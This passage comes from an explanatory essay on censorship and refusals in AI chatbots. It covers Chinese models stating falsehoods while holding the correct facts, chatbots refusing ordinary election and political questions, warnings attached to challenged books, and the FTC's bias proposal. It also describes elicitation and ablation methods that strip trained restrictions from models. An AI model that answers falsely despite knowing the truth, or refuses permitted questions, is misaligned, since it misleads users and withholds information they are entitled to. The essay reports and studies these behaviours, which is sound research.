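A downloaded copy can also be less restricted than the company's website, as *R1dacted* found with QwQ-32B. The paper's list of questions could not have measured what DeepSeek's website adds to R1, because the downloadable model already censored every question on it. (The paper's term "local censorship" can also mislead readers here. It means censorship specific to one model, wherever that model runs.)

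### Telling suppression from ignorance

Getting a model to answer in full doesn't show whether its earlier false answers came from suppression or because it lacked the correct information. *R1dacted* describes a technique that made R1 give full answers to 97.9 percent of the 10,030 questions, but a full answer can still be made up. Researchers also need to check whether the new answers are correct.

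In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked each Chinese model 90 questions, ten times each, on 12 subjects including Falun Gong, Tibet and the 1989 protests. For each question, they also collected facts that appeared in at least three of 20 answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and had another model verify them, which produced more than 1,500 reference facts. An LLM judge then recorded which of these facts each Chinese model's answers stated or contradicted.

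The researchers then tried techniques for eliciting information that a model normally withholds. Some changed the form of the conversation, some trained the model further to answer honestly, and others altered its internal calculations. None of the techniques used material about the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the models the missing facts. If a fact appeared only after the researchers used one of these techniques, it was probably already stored in the model.

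The last two columns of this table give the share of reference facts that a model stated more often than it contradicted across ten answers.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals | Facts stated normally | Facts stated with the best technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43.9% | 19.6% | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8% | 19.0% | 39.5% | 80.5% |
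| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.9% | 0% | 97.8% | Not applicable |

DeepSeek-R1's answers normally included about a quarter of the facts, but the model could produce at least 92 percent of them. A lack of knowledge can therefore explain very little of what the answers left out.

The same figures imply that R1 had the right information for at least two-thirds of the facts it usually got wrong. In normal use, it contradicted 24.8 percent of the facts more often than it stated them. With the best technique, it failed to state only 8 percent. Even if it had normally contradicted all of that 8 percent, that leaves 16.8 percent that it normally contradicted but could state correctly. The same calculation gives nearly three-quarters for MiniMax-M2.5.

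These rates don't describe Chinese models' answers in general, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and chose those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, preferring questions that led to falsehoods over those that led to refusals. The reference facts also came from an American model, so they may reflect what American models tend to mention. But neither choice explains why the same model stated so many more of the same facts after a change that gave it no new information about them.

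The test can show that a model knows a fact, but it can't prove ignorance. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best technique brought out 73 percent of the facts, while the others brought out between 18 and 61 percent. A researcher who had tried only the weaker techniques would have mistaken much of the suppression for ignorance.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers, presented as if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of its clearly untruthful answers and only 8 percent of its truthful ones. This is further evidence that the model had the correct information.

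### Recognizing a sensitive subject

Researchers can also check whether a model detects that a question is politically sensitive. They record the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the question, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the question is sensitive.

Such a probe can be accurate without revealing much about the model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, probes perfectly separated sensitive questions from control questions in all nine models. But in the models where the researcher also compared questions about food with questions about technology, probes separated those just as well. With only 48 questions and thousands of internal values for each, a probe can fit almost any division, even a random one.

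A better test is to train the probe on some political subjects and then try it on one left out of its training, such as Tibet. Probes tested this way were right 94 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general category.

A model can recognize a sensitive subject without censoring it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes for sensitive subjects were 93.8 to 99.0 percent accurate in four models that behaved very differently. When tested in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94 percent of its answers to sensitive questions, while GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, gave accurate answers 88 percent of the time. A probe alone would have made the two look almost equally censored.

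*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tests whether the internal signal affects the answers by removing it from four models. The paper concludes that this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in three of them, but the answers that people checked only weakly support that conclusion. Out of 32 answers, the number of accurate ones rose from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from six to four.

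The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but described the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. The change had apparently removed the restriction but also damaged the model's stored information about the subject. A false answer after this kind of intervention is therefore poor evidence that the model never had the correct information.

### Finding the source of a restriction

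Even with full access to the parameters, researchers can't tell who decided on a restriction, or whether anyone did. An experiment in *R1dacted* shows how easily a restriction can spread from one model to another. The researchers trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects, although none of the added examples concerned them.

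The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the restriction. Companies often train new models on the output of older ones, and could pass on a restriction this way without intending to. Rager and colleagues say that their search can't distinguish a refusal that developers trained deliberately from one the model learned by generalizing from other examples. Researchers would need the training data or company records to tell them apart.

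Most of these methods also don't work on closed models, whose parameters are secret. The automated search is a partial exception. Rager and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it needs a kind of control over the model's output that most commercial APIs don't offer.

Nor do tests of a downloaded model show what most users of the same company's app receive, because they leave out the app's filters.

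## Refusals that come from company policy

Some well-documented refusals have no known government order behind them. In 2024, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. According to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft (rightly) lack confidence in their AI chatbots*, Google said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide. Researchers can count these refusals the same way they count a Chinese chatbot's refusals about Tiananmen. But people disagree about whether to call them censorship, and some of the researchers who counted them wanted the chatbots to refuse more often.

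### Election questions in 2024

The refusals were a response to errors. In October 2023, the nonprofits AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Copilot about elections in Switzerland and two German states. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reports that a third of the answers contained factual errors. AI Forensics and the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur later found that chatbots would suggest disinformation as a campaign tactic.

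Microsoft and Google then made their chatbots refuse election questions. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) reports how well this worked. The companies acted after the investigations and, AI Forensics notes, after the European Commission had asked for information. EU law already required the largest search engines to reduce risks to elections. The Commission isn't known to have ordered any refusals, so "company policy" is a fair description, though the companies were under some government influence.

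For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. A program asked Copilot each question twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries, and recorded whether a stock refusal appeared. The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with a set of 100 queries.

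Gemini refused 98 percent of its queries and Copilot about half, while ChatGPT showed almost no special treatment of elections. Copilot's refusal rate depended heavily on language. It refused 93 percent of questions about the European election in English but only 23 percent in Greek. For the American election, its rate ranged from 96 percent in English to 20 percent in German.

In Dutch, Copilot refused 45 percent of questions about the American election and 25 percent of matching questions about the European one. That comparison used only 20 pairs of questions, too few to rule out chance. A separate test that swapped keywords within a prompt found a larger gap in the same direction, 74 percent to 39 percent. Dutch voters therefore seem to have had less protection from errors about their own election, or more access to answers about it, depending on one's view of the refusals.

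Stanusch and colleagues take the first view, treating Gemini's 98 percent as the best result and criticizing ChatGPT for answering, partly because some of its answers were wrong. For example, it said that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* also calls Gemini's refusals responsible, arguing that users are better off with no answer than a partly wrong one.

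In Pan and Xu's study, a refusal rate of 98 percent would have been extreme censorship. The researchers use the same measurement but make different assumptions about the answer the user would otherwise have received. If a third of Copilot's answers contained errors, refusing every question would prevent those errors but also withhold the two-thirds of answers that had none. Whether refusing is better depends on how harmful the errors are and how easily voters can find the information elsewhere. A refusal rate isn't enough to judge this, so an audit should also report how accurate the chatbot is when it does answer.

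### Refusals in the app and errors through the API

AlgorithmWatch ran into this problem before three German state elections in 2024. Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in a browser. Google's models answered them through the API, and between 45 and 60 percent of the answers were inaccurate. A researcher who used only the API would have reported a serious accuracy problem and missed the refusals that ordinary users received. *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, by Marsh, the organization's head of technical research, concludes that chatbots were still unsuitable as sources on political topics.

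Three months after the original tests, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the questions about the European election in four languages. Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. The rates also became more similar across languages, but only because Copilot refused less in all of them. The researchers discovered the change by chance, since Microsoft had not explained it publicly.

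These results are from tests of 2024 products, and both companies have since replaced the underlying models. Getting a comparable figure for the current apps would require running the election questions in them again.

### Bard's silence about Putin

A company's safeguard can also withhold facts that a foreign government wants withheld. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) used Russian, Ukrainian and English to ask ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (the predecessor of Gemini) about politicians. They compared the answers about Vladimir Putin's government with those about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians.

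Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search would have returned the information. Leaked data related to the Russian company Yandex indicated that the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines, and Bard's refusals generally matched them. In a later test, Gemini restricted more political subjects than Google had officially confirmed.

The match with Russian guidelines doesn't show that Google followed them. A company worried about false claims might block the most contentious names in the languages where its model makes the most mistakes, and the chatbots did produce false information more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. But Bard was less likely to refuse questions about Putin's opponents, even though it was more prone than the other chatbots to make false claims about them, which makes caution about errors a less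 convincing explanation. Whatever the reason for the refusals, they left Russian speakers who asked Bard about Putin without an answer.

### Challenged books and the difference between refusing and warning

American schools and libraries have removed many books after complaints, but these decisions don't bind AI companies. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), Xucheng Yu, Emily Knox and Haohan Wang tested whether chatbots treat such books differently anyway. They used 200 titles that the American Library Association (ALA) recorded as challenged between 2000 and 2023, including *Gender Queer*, *Beloved* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A challenge is a formal request to remove a book or restrict access to it, and many challenges fail.

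The researchers paired these with 200 books of similar age and genre that they considered unchallenged, such as *Pride and Prejudice*. They asked six models 17 questions about every book and collected 40,800 answers. Some questions were general, such as a request for a plot summary. In others, the user was a 13-year-old reader, a parent or a teacher.

Software searched the answers for refusals, for warnings such as "mature content," and for hesitation such as "it depends on." It also recorded which subjects each answer mentioned and how the answer recommended the book. A manual check of a tenth of the answers matched the software's results 94 percent of the time.

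| Model | Refusals, challenged books (of 3,400) | Refusals, other books (of 3,400) | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, other books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 37.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 1 | 47.9% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 0 | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 7 | 0 | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0 | 1 | 51.9% | 39.1% |

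The models refused 30 times, or in 0.07 percent of cases, so a user would almost never encounter a refusal. Twenty-seven of the refusals concerned challenged books. Answers about the two groups of books were about equally long, so the models weren't saying less about the challenged ones.

Warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for challenged books, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues treat the 17 answers about each book as independent, which overstates the precision of these estimates. The difference is probably still real, because even if answers about the same book are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.2), the smallest gap, Claude's 8.4 points, is more than three standard errors.

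The gap is harder to interpret because many of the warnings may be accurate. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 65 percent of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5 percent of the others. A warning about *Fifty Shades of Grey* may reflect the book's content rather than its history of complaints. Unchallenged books with similar amounts of sexual content would have been a better comparison. The unchallenged group also includes *The Kite Runner*, which the ALA ranked among the ten most challenged books of 2017.

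Some of the questions ask for warnings. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a request to explain why a book had been challenged. An accurate answer about *Gender Queer* has to mention that people objected to explicit images, and the software may count the word "explicit" as a warning. Similarly, a parent who asks what content to be aware of wants a list. For the four general questions, the gap was only 2.7 to 5.8 points. (The paper's figures don't fully agree. The average gap is 11.2 points across models but 9.1 across questions, although every model received every question.)

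Yu and colleagues also conclude that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, because 87.5 percent of answers about those books mention sexual content. But 44.5 percent of answers about the other books also mention it, a difference of 43 points. The share of books that actually contain sexual content differs by about 60 points between the two groups. By these estimates, the models understate the contrast, although they seem to bring up sex too often for both groups.

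An answer with a warning still gives the user the information, so it isn't selective exclusion. The warning might discourage a parent from letting a child read the book, which would resemble Roberts's idea of friction, but the study didn't test any readers. The study also doesn't establish the "shift" from refusal to warning that Yu and colleagues describe, because they collected all the answers in February 2026 and have no earlier results for comparison.

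DeepSeek and Qwen behaved much like the American models here. Both come from companies whose models often refuse or reframe questions about Chinese politics, so a low refusal rate on one contested subject is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

### How developers test their own models

AI companies run their own tests of political refusals. Anthropic published one in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. Each pair approached one topic from the left and from the right. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether they were refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 refused 9 percent and Grok 4 refused almost none.

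OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. An LLM judge scored the answers for five faults, one of which was refusing for political reasons. OpenAI reported that such refusals were rare and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

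That last figure depends on its denominator, because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones.

Unlike outsiders, a developer can sample real conversations, test a model before release, and check whether a refusal was intended. It can also compare versions of the model with and without a filter, which would show the filter's effect directly.

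But the developer also chooses the topics, writes the scoring rules and often supplies the judge, and it can train its next model to do well on the same test. Publishing the questions and code, as Anthropic did, lets others repeat the test and look for such problems, though they would still need to add subjects the developer left out. For instance, Anthropic's low figures cover American politics but not criticism of foreign rulers, which the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 often refused to write for the Oversight Board.

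Both companies also mainly aimed to measure bias between left and right. A model that refused everything would look balanced, so the refusal rate has to appear separately from any balance score.

### Is a private refusal censorship?

Gizmodo's *We Tested AI Censorship* uses "censorship" for any refusal by a chatbot. In its 2024 test of 20 controversial questions, Gemini declined ten, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined the same three, and Grok declined none. The argument for this usage is that a user who gets no answer learns equally little whether a regulator or a company's lawyers decided on the refusal. The argument is stronger because, as the Oversight Board points out, many products use the same few models.

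The objection is that this usage groups together very different acts, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb and refusing to name the winner of an election. The user may also have alternatives. Someone Gemini refused in 2024 could ask ChatGPT or Grok, whereas every chatbot operating legally in China must follow the same rules.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, defend companies' right to make these choices. They argue that developers make editorial judgments, as newspapers do, when they choose a model's training data, objectives and behavior. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups extend this reasoning to chatbots. In their view, the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects private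 speakers from the government, so only a government can violate it.

This argument concerns American law and doesn't establish that private refusals are harmless. A newspaper can legally ignore a scandal, for example, but its readers still don't hear about it. The groups call concentration in the AI industry a genuine concern, but they want competition law to deal with it.

Researchers can count refusals without settling this dispute, as long as they also report what is known about who decided on them. This needs care in cases like the European election refusals, where the companies made their decision after officials had raised questions and a general legal duty was already in place.

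### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

Some critics worry more about governments accusing AI companies of bias to change their chatbots' answers than about what the companies withhold. This dispute became concrete on July 1, 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a policy on AI systems that give distorted answers. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a policy.

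ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by an American law firm, sets out the reasoning. Companies lead consumers to expect the best answer the technology can give, and consumers rely on it. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. A state law that requires such steering would conflict with federal law, which would override it. The FTC (2026) names Colorado's AI law as an example.

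The proposal excuses ordinary errors as limits of the technology. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and restrictions on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A company could keep a slant in its chatbot if it disclosed the slant prominently. But Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law.

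The proposal drew more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, fully supported the proposal, arguing that people who buy a product advertised as useful and reliable would not expect it to favor liberal positions. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues goals they wouldn't expect, but objected that the FTC had read a sweeping promise of accuracy into ordinary advertising.

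Public Knowledge and its partners want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They compare it to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print an agency-approved disclaimer. They also warn that its vague wording would let officials pressure companies informally, and that a later administration could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science. Some conservative and libertarian groups also criticized the proposal. The Cato Institute called it absurd to judge a model's accuracy the way the FTC judges health claims for dietary supplements.

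The choice of examples adds to the suspicion. CyberScoop found that the proposal's footnotes cite Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, more than half a dozen times. They don't mention Elon Musk's public interventions in Grok's answers. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples of distorted answers are hypothetical, while the Oversight Board had collected thousands of real ones.

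The FTC would also have to measure the distortion. A visible refusal is hard to call deceptive, because the user can see it. The proposal would therefore apply more naturally to omissions and slanted answers, but even Yang and colleagues' expert raters often disagreed about those. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while the other two added Henry Ford, and no benchmark can show which list is the "best" output.

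ZwillGen suggests that the FTC instead hold companies to their own claims. If a company advertises a low rate of political refusals, for example, the agency could ask for the test results behind the figure. This would give developers a reason to test carefully without requiring the government to decide which political answers are correct.

The FTC accepted comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31. In August, CyberScoop described the agency as still considering whether to act on it. A final statement wouldn't have the force of law, but companies would learn from it what the FTC intends to pursue, and they might change their models to avoid an investigation. If they removed accurate information for that reason, there would be a much stronger case for calling it censorship than there is for the election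 refusals. To detect such a change, researchers would need answers saved before the policy took effect and evidence of why the company changed its model.
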